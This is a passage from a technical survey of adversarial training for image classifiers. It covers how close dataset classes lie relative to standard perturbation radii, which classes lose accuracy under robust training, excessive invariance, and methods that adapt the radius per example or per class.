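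The 43 classes in a dataset of German traffic signs are much closer together. Their smallest ℓ∞ distance is 0.07, barely above the 0.063 at which balls of radius 8/255 touch. In the ℓ2 norm, the closest signs from different classes are 0.90 apart, so their balls overlap at a radius of 0.5, the usual ℓ2 choice for CIFAR-10. The smallest ℓ2 distance between CIFAR-10 classes is 3.61, far above the distance of 1 at which balls of that radius touch. A radius that is harmless on one dataset can therefore be too large on another with images of the same size, and whether the balls overlap can depend on the norm.

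### What the 1-nearest-neighbor classifier shows

A 1-nearest-neighbor classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Let a be the distance from an input to the closest training example of its own class, and b the distance to the closest one of any other class. Moving the input by ε can raise a by at most ε and lower b by at most ε, so the prediction stays correct as long as b − a is greater than 2ε. For a training example, a is zero, so if all differently labeled training examples are more than 2ε apart, the classifier is perfectly robust on the training set without adversarial training. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) gives a similar proof for a two-layer network that computes ℓ∞ distances and needs about one hidden unit per training example.

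Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, tested the idea on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Their classifier uses ℓ2 distances, so guaranteeing robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires the classes to be at least 3.48 apart in the ℓ2 norm, twice the ℓ2 length of the largest allowed change. The 3.61 that Risse and colleagues measured just meets this condition. Robust accuracy on the training images was 100% for every pair, both at the ℓ∞ radius and at an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

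The result was much worse on test images. The table shows averages over the 45 pairs, and guessing would give a clean accuracy of 50%. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalizes a network when its prediction changes within the ball. Hagai and Weiss used it to train networks against the ℓ∞ adversary and tuned its settings for each pair.

| Test accuracy | 1-nearest-neighbor | TRADES |
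|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.1% | 92.7% |
| ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 58.8% | 73.4% |
| ℓ2 radius 1.74 | 53.0% | 27.9% |

The nearest-neighbor classifier is more robust than TRADES to an adversary that TRADES was not trained on, but it misclassifies a quarter of the unperturbed images. Separation makes robustness possible on the examples measured, but new images can still be hard to classify because *a* is no longer zero for them. Hagai and Weiss prove that test accuracy reaches 100% only as the number of training examples goes to infinity.

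*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) shows that the nearest-neighbor classifier is correct everywhere within ε of two class manifolds a distance s apart if every point of each manifold has a training example within s − 2ε. For CIFAR-10, with s = 0.212 and ε = 0.031, that distance is 0.15. The average distance from a training image to its nearest neighbor is about 0.48, roughly three times as much. On a manifold with k dimensions, halving the spacing takes about 2ᵏ times as many examples. If the CIFAR-10 classes have ten dimensions, the lower of the two estimates by Salvatore and colleagues, reaching a spacing of 0.15 would take around 100,000 times as many images. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so fewer might be enough.

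Training on balls can need even more data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider a learner that is correct within s/2 of every training example and may behave arbitrarily elsewhere. This learner needs a training example within s/2 − ε of every point in each class, half the distance that the nearest-neighbor classifier needs. They prove that, for two flat, parallel classes, it needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbor classifier, or about 1,000 times when k is 20. This is a worst case, because real networks do not behave arbitrarily between the balls.

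*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves a tradeoff between how fast clean error and robust error fall with more data. For a broad family of distributions and a range of radii, no classifier can reach the best worst-case rate for both.

### Why a finite sample overstates the separation

Adding examples can lower the smallest distance between two classes but never raise it. Risse and colleagues found a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on MNIST using 10,000 images. Yang and colleagues found 0.212 and 0.737 using the full training sets of 50,000 and 60,000 images. The underlying classes also include images outside these datasets, so the true distance between them can't be larger than the measured one.

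An experiment with shuffled labels indicates how large this effect is. Yang and colleagues assigned the CIFAR-10 labels at random, so every class came from the same distribution and the true separation was zero. The smallest distance between classes was still 0.125 between training images and 0.098 between test and training images. Both exceed 2ε for a radius of 8/255, so that radius would look safe by this test even though the classes are indistinguishable.

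The minimum distance between images with different labels is larger with the true labels than with random ones (0.212 against 0.125 on CIFAR-10, and 0.094 against 0.012 on SVHN), so the very closest images tend to share a class. But the average distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest one with a different label is almost the same, at 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones. For a typical image, the nearest image of its own class is about as far away as the nearest image of another class.

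Shuffling the labels gives different labels to about 90% of all pairs, so 0.125 is probably close to the smallest distance between any two CIFAR-10 training images. If so, dividing the same images into much finer classes would still leave the distances between classes above 2ε for ε = 8/255, however alike the classes looked. A distance below 2ε proves that two examples conflict, but a larger distance is weak evidence that similar classes, such as bird species or car models, are safe.

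The measurements also cannot rule out data like the model used by Tsipras and colleagues, which has thousands of weak features. Yang and colleagues reject that model for images because its classes are not separated, but a nearest-neighbor search on a sample from it would find the classes well separated, as it does for images.

The balls around training examples are a poor guide to whether classes are too close, because they can fill very little of the region within ε of a class manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give a formula for comparing the two volumes. By this formula, if a flat ten-dimensional class lies in a 3,072-dimensional space and its examples form a regular grid dense enough for their ℓ2 balls to cover the class, the balls fill less than four trillionths of the surrounding region. The regions around two classes can therefore overlap in many places where no two training balls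 do.

### Whether 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, write that robustness at the commonly used radii is infeasible "because the balls around images of different classes overlap", and propose a separate radius for each image. Their main illustration is a training image of a bird whose ball contains images that look like deer. They also show training images that their method gave a small radius. Many of these are ambiguous, and perturbing them by up to 16 levels makes them look like another class.

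The claim that classes overlap at 8/255 is wrong for the training images. An overlap requires two images from different classes within 16 levels of each other, and the closest such pair is 54 levels apart. Yang and colleagues report this distance as the minimum, so no other statistic, such as the mean, could be smaller. But the deer in the illustration are not in the training set, and Balaji and colleagues judged them by eye without measuring distances between photographs. Their claim is about images that could exist, which no search through a dataset can rule out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying classes may be close, with the close images too rare to appear in the test set.

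How common such images are depends on what counts as an image. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) considers every possible arrangement of pixel values. It proves that as images get larger, the distance from almost any image in a class to the nearest image outside it becomes vanishingly small compared with the typical distance between two images. Most of these arrangements are noise that no camera would record, so the theorem has little relevance to photographs.

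*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses data closer to real images, produced by a network that generates CIFAR-like pictures. Its bound implies that, for a quarter of these pictures, any classifier is vulnerable to some change with an L2 norm at most a tenth of the image's. For an image with all values at half brightness, a tenth of the norm is about 2.8. Changing each value by at most 8/255 gives a norm of at most 1.74, so the bound is compatible with full robustness at this commonly used radius.

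Human judgments support Balaji and colleagues better than pixel distances do. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people rejected the original label of about 10% of the altered images. Robust accuracy extrapolated to unlimited computing power and perfect training data also levels off near 90%. Hagai and Weiss, by contrast, looked at perturbed training images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, which includes every change within 8/255, and judged that the class never changed. Both findings can hold if such small changes alter the apparent class of only a minority of images. Bartoldson and colleagues also selected images on which an attack had already fooled a very robust network, and such attacks are more likely to alter what people see than attacks on ordinary networks.

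Some photographs are ambiguous even before they are perturbed. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) shows a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If one image can belong to two classes, the classes have no separation, so the relevant measure is how often such images occur. Zhang and Sun estimate this overlap from data, spread it over the perturbation ball, and conclude that no classifier can have a certified robust accuracy, where a proof covers the whole ball, above 67.49% on CIFAR-10. This figure is probably too low as a limit on robustness itself, since the best network on RobustBench keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Robustness could be limited to 67.49% only if AutoAttack missed successful attacks on at least 7% of the test images.

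So a radius of 8/255 appears too large for a minority of CIFAR-10 images, in the sense that people would relabel some points in their balls. This does not prove that the radius is why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Balaji and colleagues expect a network that is robust around the bird to misclassify nearby deer "that come along at test time". The CIFAR-10 test set contains no such deer, because every test image is at least 56 levels from every training image of another class. The lost accuracy on that test set must have a less direct cause, such as weak features that the adversary can reverse or too few training examples.

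## How to tell that a trained model has lost fine distinctions

Distances between images can show that a radius is too large for a dataset, but not what training has done to a particular network. Finding that out takes a comparison with a second network that has the same architecture, data and training schedule but a perturbation radius of zero. Four measurements, in this order, locate the damage:

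1. Clean accuracy for each class shows where the network has become worse.
2. The confusion matrix, which counts how often images of each class receive each label, shows whether the errors fall on similar classes.
3. The probabilities that the network gives to two similar classes show whether its output still separates them.
4. Repeating these measurements at several training radii shows whether the damage grows with the radius.

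### Clean accuracy by class

Average accuracy can hide a large loss in one class. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary training of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The table shows the two classes with the lowest clean accuracy and the two with the highest after ordinary training.

| Class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
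|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Automobile | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |

The adversarially trained network has an average clean accuracy of 84.5%, but it misclassifies about a third of unperturbed cat images. Accuracy falls by 23.5 percentage points on cats and only 2.9 on ships. With 1,000 test images per class, the sampling error is about 1.5 points, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

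The loss of accuracy is more even when measured relative to each class's starting error rate. The error rate roughly triples for cats, from 11.3% to 34.8%, and more than triples for automobiles, from 1.8% to 6.1%. Part of the gap between the two classes may therefore exist only because cats were harder to classify to begin with.

Xu and colleagues consider this possibility and use a simple model to argue that adversarial training also favors easy classes. In the model, two equally common Gaussian classes have opposite means, and one is more spread out than the other. The best robust linear classifier places its boundary closer to the spread-out class than the best ordinary one does. For the example they plot, their formulas give clean errors of 1.1% for the ordinary classifier and 1.5% for the robust one on the spread-out class, and 0.8% and 0.5% on the compact class. The average error hardly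 changes, so the gap between classes can widen without a general loss of accuracy. But the effect is tiny compared with the loss on cats.

Later studies found the same weak classes. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), Benz, Zhang and colleagues report that clean accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class was about 9 points below the average after ordinary training and about 30 points below it after adversarial training. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021), Tian, Kuang and colleagues tested four defenses against five attacks. Automobiles had the highest robust accuracy and cats the lowest in all 20 combinations. Cats and deer are still the most vulnerable classes in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025).

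Robust accuracy by class is weaker evidence of damage than clean accuracy. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, found that attacks on ordinary networks also succeed more often on some classes than on others. On CIFAR-100, their adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 28% on average and zero on its worst class. The zero alone does not show whether the network recognizes that class in unattacked images.

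These older studies report average clean accuracies between 79% and 85%, well below the 93.6% of the top network on RobustBench. One network in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) is still close to that range, with 85.66% clean accuracy and 54.08% robust accuracy under the strongest of three attacks. In the network of Xu and colleagues, the error rate for cats was 2.2 times the average. If the same ratio held for the top RobustBench network, it would misclassify about 14% of unperturbed cats. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows why the older figures for single classes do not apply to newer networks.

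### Where the errors go

If adversarial training has blurred cats and dogs in particular, the missing cats should turn up among the dogs. Tian and colleagues counted the labels that a network trained with TRADES gave to the 1,000 cats in the test set:

| Label | Unperturbed | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 710 | 262 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
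| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| Any of the four vehicles | 42 | 97 |

Dog is the most common wrong label for unperturbed cats, but it accounts for less than a third of the errors. If the two classes had merged completely, as B and C do on the line, the network would give cats and dogs the same output. Instead, it labels 710 unperturbed cats correctly and 88 as dogs. The number labeled as dogs comes close to the number labeled correctly only under attack.

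The direction of the errors also matters, because if a model labels many cats as dogs but few dogs as cats, the boundary may have moved toward the cats without the model losing the distinction. For robust CIFAR-10 networks under attack, *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports largely symmetric confusion matrices, with most errors inside a few pairs of classes. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) reports that attacks easily change the predicted class from one animal to another but seldom from an animal to a vehicle. This separation between animals and vehicles is clearer in robust networks than in ordinary ones. Adversarial training thus seems to preserve the coarse distinction better than the fine ones.

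With hundreds of classes, the confusion matrix has too many entries to inspect one by one. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) scores each pair of classes by how often attacks cause one to be classified as the other and by how close their average internal features are. The method also accounts for class sizes. Such a score can produce a shortlist of pairs to examine.

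Retraining without one of the two classes tests whether that class is responsible for the errors. In one experiment by Tian and colleagues, an attack made the network classify 200 images of cats as dogs. After retraining on a dataset without dogs, the network classified 119 of those images correctly under attack, so the boundary with dogs had been the main obstacle for them. The other 81 were still misclassified, so the attack could also push them into other classes.

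Similar backgrounds can also cause a model to confuse classes. When Tian and colleagues gave all 1,000 cat images a white background, robust accuracy on them rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. They also added colored backgrounds to MNIST digits and found that networks under attack confused digits that had similar backgrounds. It is therefore worthwhile to look at the misclassified images before attributing the errors to similar classes.

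### Confidence on a close pair

The predicted label shows only which class has the highest probability. To measure how evenly a network spreads probability across classes, Tian and colleagues calculate the variance of the probabilities for each image and average it over a class. With ten classes, the result is 0.09 if the network always gives one class all the probability, 0.04 if it always splits the probability evenly between two classes, and 0 if it always gives every class one tenth. Deer had the lowest average variance in all four defenses, and cats had the second lowest.

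This variance does not identify the class that receives the remaining probability, and one of the four defenses gave low values for every class. A more specific test uses only the probabilities for the two classes in question:

r = p_cat / (p_cat + p_dog)

The test repeatedly draws one cat and one dog at random and counts how often the cat has the higher r, with a tie counting as half. A score of 100% means the outputs separate the classes perfectly, and 50% means they contain no information about the difference. In the example where B was three times as common as C and the radius was 0.1, the ratio was ¾ for both classes, so the score would be 50%.

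The score does not depend on where the network places the boundary. If the score is high but clean accuracy on cats is low, the network can still tell cats from dogs, and a different threshold would correctly classify many of the cats it now misses.

Reweighting experiments suggest that much of the loss is of this recoverable kind. Xu and colleagues gave more weight to classes with high errors, which raised the clean accuracy of the worst class from 66.2% to 77.5% and lowered the average only from 84.5% to 84.0%. Pethick and colleagues sampled difficult classes more often. Clean accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.3% for the worst class and from 82.4% to 83.1% on average, while average robust accuracy fell from 51.4% to 50.1%. Both methods kept the same radius, so some of the loss was avoidable at that radius.

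The loss in average accuracy can be larger. Benz and colleagues reduced the worst class's shortfall from about 30 to about 10 percentage points, but average clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75% and average robust accuracy from 48.8% to 40.2%.

### Raising the training radius

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 at four radii and attacked all of them at 16/255. The table shows robust accuracy for a 50-layer network under a one-step attack.

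| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

As expected, training at a larger radius improves average robust accuracy against an attack at 16/255, but robust accuracy on cats and deer falls. Ma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training trades performance on vulnerable classes for robustness on the others, and they prove a similar result for linear classifiers and two Gaussian classes.

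However, the attack was weak, so the 12.0% accuracy on cats overstates the robustness of the network trained at 4/255. Against 20 PGD steps, that network's average robust accuracy was 3.3%. The table also omits clean accuracies, so it does not show how well the networks recognize unperturbed cats.

In the example with three classes on a line, clean accuracy falls suddenly once the radius reaches the full separation of B and C. Real classes contain pairs of images at many distances, so the fall would be more gradual. It should still occur mostly in the close pair of classes, and begin at a larger radius for pairs of classes that are farther apart. A steady decline in every class points to a more general cause.

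### Excessive invariance

All these checks use images whose correct label is known. A network can pass them and still fail on images inside the ball that belong to a different class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this failure excessive invariance. They define an invariance adversarial example as a changed image x* that meets three conditions:

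- x* lies within ε of an image x that the network classifies correctly.
- The network gives x* and x the same label.
- People assign x* to a different class from x.

Standard tests of robust accuracy assume that the original label stays correct throughout the norm ball, so they count only changes in the model's answer as errors. They therefore miss cases where the correct label changes within the ball but the model gives the same answer.

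Tramèr and colleagues tested the assumption on MNIST. For each of 100 random test digits, a program found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the test digit toward it within a perturbation limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labeled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

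Everyone agreed on 98 out of 100 unmodified digits. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the usual choice for MNIST, the program's alterations changed the label people gave in 21% of cases, and the hand-made alterations did so in 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often several networks gave the new human label to the successfully altered digits. At a radius of 0.3, a network with ordinary training did so for 33% of them, and a network adversarially trained at that radius did so for none. At 0.4, the figures for the two networks were 51% and 16%. The zero at 0.3 is almost unavoidable, because a network that is robust throughout the ball has to keep its original answer and is therefore wrong wherever people change theirs. The more important result is that people changed their label so often within the standard radius.

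The gap also appears when the limit is on the number of pixels changed. Successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The ordinary network's predictions matched the new human labels 80% of the time, compared with 38% for a defense designed for this kind of change.

A network can be provably robust and still lose fine distinctions. One network had a certified robust accuracy of at least 87% at radius 0.4. On all 100 of the program's alterations at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made alterations, agreement fell to 12%, about the same as random guessing.

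The disagreement grew with the training radius, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 showed more of it than the ordinary network. A network trained at 0.2 also did worse than the ordinary network on digits altered by 0.3 or more, beyond its training radius.

A nearest-neighbor search would not have predicted this, since balls with a radius of 0.3 around MNIST training images from different classes do not overlap. Tramèr and colleagues found smaller changes that alter an image's class because their search included rotated and shifted digits, and because an image can change class before it matches an existing example.

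A network can have high test accuracy and still be excessively invariant. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that MNIST contains features that predict the label and survive large changes but do not define the digit. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8, even after changes of up to 0.4. A network that relies on such features can do well on the test set because the test digits are centered like the training digits. Adding rotations and shifts during training increased agreement with people, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

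The same check works on other datasets. An experimenter picks two images that are close together, moves the first toward the second as far as ε allows, and asks people to label the result. In the ℓ∞ norm, clipping every value of the second image to within ε of the first gives the allowed image closest to the second. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labelers. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues indicates that the problem is smaller at 8/255.

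### The layout of classes inside the network

A network turns an image into a list of internal features, called a representation, before it calculates the class probabilities. Two classes can move closer together there before the predicted labels change. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, measures this with a ratio called the Trajectory Deviation Index:

TDI = average distance between two images of the same class / average distance between class centers

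A TDI of 1 means two images of the same class are typically as far apart as the centers of two classes. Lower values mean tighter, better separated classes. On CIFAR-10, a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) had a TDI of 1.093 after ordinary training. Adversarial training with a radius of 4/255 raised it to 1.353, with a standard deviation of 0.020 over three runs.

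The adversarially trained network was nevertheless much more stable. Rajput's estimate of how strongly the representation reacts to small input changes fell from 34.58 to 2.99. Rajput's explanation is that adversarial training suppresses sensitivity in the directions the attack uses but need not suppress it equally in others. The theory allows for a worse layout but does not prove that one must occur in a deep network.

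The higher TDI after adversarial training is only limited evidence of lost distinctions. A simple classifier using the sixth layer was correct for 67.3% of images after adversarial training and 68.2% after ordinary training, so almost all the usable information was still there. A related method, virtual adversarial training, also had a worse TDI than ordinary training (1.276), yet classification from its sixth layer was 78.75% accurate. The ranking also reversed under random noise at a level of 0.2, where the TDI was 1.892 after adversarial training and 2.468 after ordinary training.

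The experiment was small. The ordinary network reached only about 70% clean accuracy, its TDI comes from a single run, and Rajput did not test TRADES. The index averages over all classes, so it could rise even if the separation between cats and dogs stayed the same. Calculating the ratio for one pair of classes at a time would make it more useful for finding lost distinctions, especially alongside a simple classifier trained to separate the same pair.

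### Ruling out other causes

Low clean accuracy on the training images can mean that the model is too small or that the radius is too large. Training a larger network at the same radius can distinguish the two, because extra capacity cannot fix errors caused by overlap between the norm balls of different classes.

Architecture seems to have little influence on which classes are difficult. Benz and colleagues recorded how far each class was above or below a network's average and compared these profiles using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern. The values were above 0.93 for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and above 0.92 for five adversarially trained networks on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues also saw unequal losses in a larger network. A larger network may still reduce the size of the loss, since these comparisons concern only the pattern across classes.

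**There is too little data.** In this case, the network separates the pair well on training images but poorly on test images. Another check is to train on a quarter, half and all of the data. If accuracy on the pair still rises between half and all of the data, more images would probably help. The adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues had a large gap between training and test accuracy across all classes. But *Improving Fast Adversarial Training via Self-Knowledge Guidance* (2024) found clear differences between classes in both clean and robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, so poor generalization cannot explain all of the inequality.

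**The network has overfitted to the attack.** Some fast methods train on an attack with a single gradient step, and the network can learn to recognize the particular changes this step produces without becoming robust in the rest of the ball. The clearest sign is higher accuracy on attacked images than on unperturbed ones. A competent attack could never produce this result, since it could always leave an image unchanged. Robust accuracy also collapses when the network is tested with more PGD steps and with AutoAttack. In a slower form of overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on held-out images, which can be detected by measuring both after every pass through the data.

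If a larger network trained with more data and a stronger attack still confuses two classes, but training with a smaller radius lets the model tell them apart, the radius is the most likely cause of the confusion.

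## Fitting the radius or the region to each example

If the fixed ball causes the damage, training can keep the min-max objective and change the ball. Most published methods change only the radius. In the earlier example, with class B at 1.00 and class C at 1.04, the balls overlap only if their radii add up to at least 0.04, so B could keep a radius of 0.03 if C's were below 0.01. Training could also reshape the regions so that both end at 1.02 where they face each other and stay wide on the far side. A third option is to keep the overlap and change the label there, teaching the classifier to give B and C one half each.

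### Instance adaptive adversarial training

Balaji and colleagues give every training image its own radius. Ideally it would be the largest radius at which the ball contains no image of another class. Nobody can compute that, so their method, instance adaptive adversarial training, checks whether an attack on the current network succeeds and adjusts the radius accordingly. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10, it works as follows, with radii in levels out of 255:

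1. During a warm-up of 5 epochs (passes through the data), every image has a radius of 8.
2. After the warm-up, the algorithm looks up the image's stored radius ε and runs ten PGD steps at the larger radius ε + γ, where γ is 1.9. If the network still classifies the image correctly, ε + γ becomes the candidate radius.
3. If the attack succeeds, the algorithm attacks again at ε. The candidate is ε if the network now gets the image right and ε − γ if it doesn't.
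4. The algorithm smooths the change. The new radius is (1 − β) times the stored one plus β times the candidate, with β = 0.1.
5. It attacks the image once more at the new radius and trains on the result. If the network misclassifies the unperturbed image, it trains on the unperturbed image instead.

Because of the smoothing, a radius changes by at most 0.19 levels per epoch, so it takes at least 42 epochs to get from 8 to 16 or from 8 to zero. The search also makes training slower, because it runs two or three attacks per image in each epoch instead of one. The radii settle near 11 on average, with some far above 8 and others below it.

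The table compares this method with training at a fixed radius of 8/255. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under 1,000 PGD steps at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed | Clean, adaptive | Robust, fixed | Robust, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
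| CIFAR-100, wide network | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the clean accuracy of the wide network on CIFAR-10 is 90.67%.)

A smaller fixed radius would also raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained networks at every whole-number radius from 1 to 8 levels for comparison. The adaptive networks had a better combination of the two accuracies than any of the fixed-radius networks. The gain in clean accuracy was about twice as large on CIFAR-100, which fits the idea that a uniform radius does more harm when there are more classes to confuse.

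The trade-off is larger on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The fixed radius there was 16/255. The adaptive method warmed up for 30 epochs at that radius and had a lower limit of 4/255. The results are for a 50-layer network.

| Attack radius | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 50.99% | 62.71% |
| 4/255 | 50.89% | 61.52% |
| 8/255 | 49.11% | 54.63% |
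| 12/255 | 44.71% | 39.90% |
| 16/255 | 35.82% | 22.72% |

The adaptive network is better up to 8/255 and much worse at 16/255. One would expect roughly the same pattern from a smaller fixed radius. Since the only fixed radius in the ImageNet comparison is 16/255, the results don't show that individual radii caused the gain. The attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which makes them weaker than attacks that can target any wrong class.

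### Max-margin training

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, also adapt only the radius, but they derive it from the network's margin. The margin of an example is the length of the shortest change that makes the network misclassify it:

d(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ such that the network misclassifies x + δ

Lowering the loss at the misclassified point closest to an example, with a suitable step size, provably increases that example's margin. The right training radius for each example is therefore its margin, which changes as the network learns.

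To estimate the margin, the algorithm runs PGD at the image's stored radius, then uses binary search along the line from the image through the attacked version to find where the prediction changes. The distance from the image to that point becomes the new stored radius. Images that the network already misclassifies, or whose margin is above a chosen limit, get no adversarial training in that round. Training on boundary points alone made the loss so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary. Ding and colleagues therefore give the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image a weight of one third.

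Their analysis also explains how a fixed radius can fail. Suppose the network misclassifies an image once it has moved three levels, and the training radius is eight. Training then lowers the loss at a point well beyond the boundary. That loss can fall because the network becomes less confident in the wrong class at that point, while the boundary stays where it is or even moves closer to the image. If the radius is smaller than the margin, however, lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the margin.

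Ding and colleagues checked this on 500 CIFAR-10 training images with the ℓ2 norm. After training at a fixed radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had a margin below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training. They write that fixed-radius training "gives up" on the hard images while enlarging margins that are already large.

The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the ℓ∞ norm. An image counts as robust only if 320 PGD attacks on it, most of them transferred from other networks, all fail.

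| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Fixed radius 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| Fixed radius 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| Max-margin, limit 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| Max-margin, limit 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

Max-margin training is much less sensitive to a badly chosen setting than training with a fixed radius. A network trained at a fixed radius of 24/255 does no better than guessing, while a max-margin limit of 32/255 does little harm because most images never reach it. However, TRADES is almost six points more robust at 8/255.

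### Radii from the network's confidence

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, avoid the search for a radius. They calculate it from the network's probabilities for the unperturbed image:

εᵢ = (8/255) · exp(α · m)

Here m is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class, so it lies between −1 and 1. With α = 0.58, the paper's value for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the radius ranges from 4.5/255 for a confidently misclassified image to 14.3/255 for a confidently correct one. A second version replaces m with a measure of how far the other classes' probabilities are from the correct class's. This measure is never negative, so the radius never falls below 8/255.

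Both versions raised robustness with little effect on clean accuracy. For a wide network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.92% to 54.16% with the first version and 54.08% with the second. Clean accuracy was 86.21% with neither version, 86.82% with the first and 86.09% with the second. On Tiny ImageNet, the first version raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 48.83% to 51.21% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 17.91% to 19.75%.

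The second version does about as well without shrinking any ball below the usual size. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from larger balls around easy images, and little from smaller balls around images near another class. Part of the gain may also come from the training schedule, since the first 80 of 110 epochs used a radius of 4/255.

### Radii for whole classes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, set one radius per class and give harder classes larger radii, the opposite of what Balaji and colleagues do. They base this on the observation that a class is hard mainly because of its neighbors. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes when they trained a network on cats and four other kinds of animal, but the highest when they trained a network on the same cat images and four non-animal classes.

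After 70 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, the method records the average probability p_i(j) that the network gives to class j on images of class i. For each pair of classes, it then transfers weight from the easier class to the harder one. The amount is p_hard(easy) · p_easy(easy), times a constant that is 1 for CIFAR-10. Suppose the network gives cat images an average probability of 0.5 for cat and 0.15 for dog, and gives dog images an average of 0.6 for dog. The transfer is 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. If these were the only two classes, cats would have a weight of 1.09 and dogs 0.91, which would change a common radius of 8 levels to 8.7 for cats and 7.3 for dogs. The weight also multiplies the class's ordinary loss.

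The radii in this example still add up to 16 levels, so two balls that overlapped before still overlap by the same amount. The change moves the boundary away from the cats and toward the dogs. DAFA therefore divides the space between close classes more evenly but does not remove the overlap between their balls.

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the worst class rose from 21.31% to 30.53%, while average robust accuracy fell only from 49.80% to 49.05%. Most of the worst-class gain came from the loss weights, since changing them alone raised accuracy to 28.10%, compared with 23.64% from changing only the radii. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy on the worst class rose only from 1.33% to 2.33%.

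*Taming the Long Tail* (2026) applies unequal radii to classes of unequal size. It analyzes two Gaussian classes with the same spread σ, one of them K times as common as the other. For a linear classifier whose weights w are fixed, it derives the pair of radii that puts the best robust boundary midway between the classes, as if they were equally common:

(A − ε_common)² − (A − ε_rare)² = 2σ² log K / ‖w‖₁²

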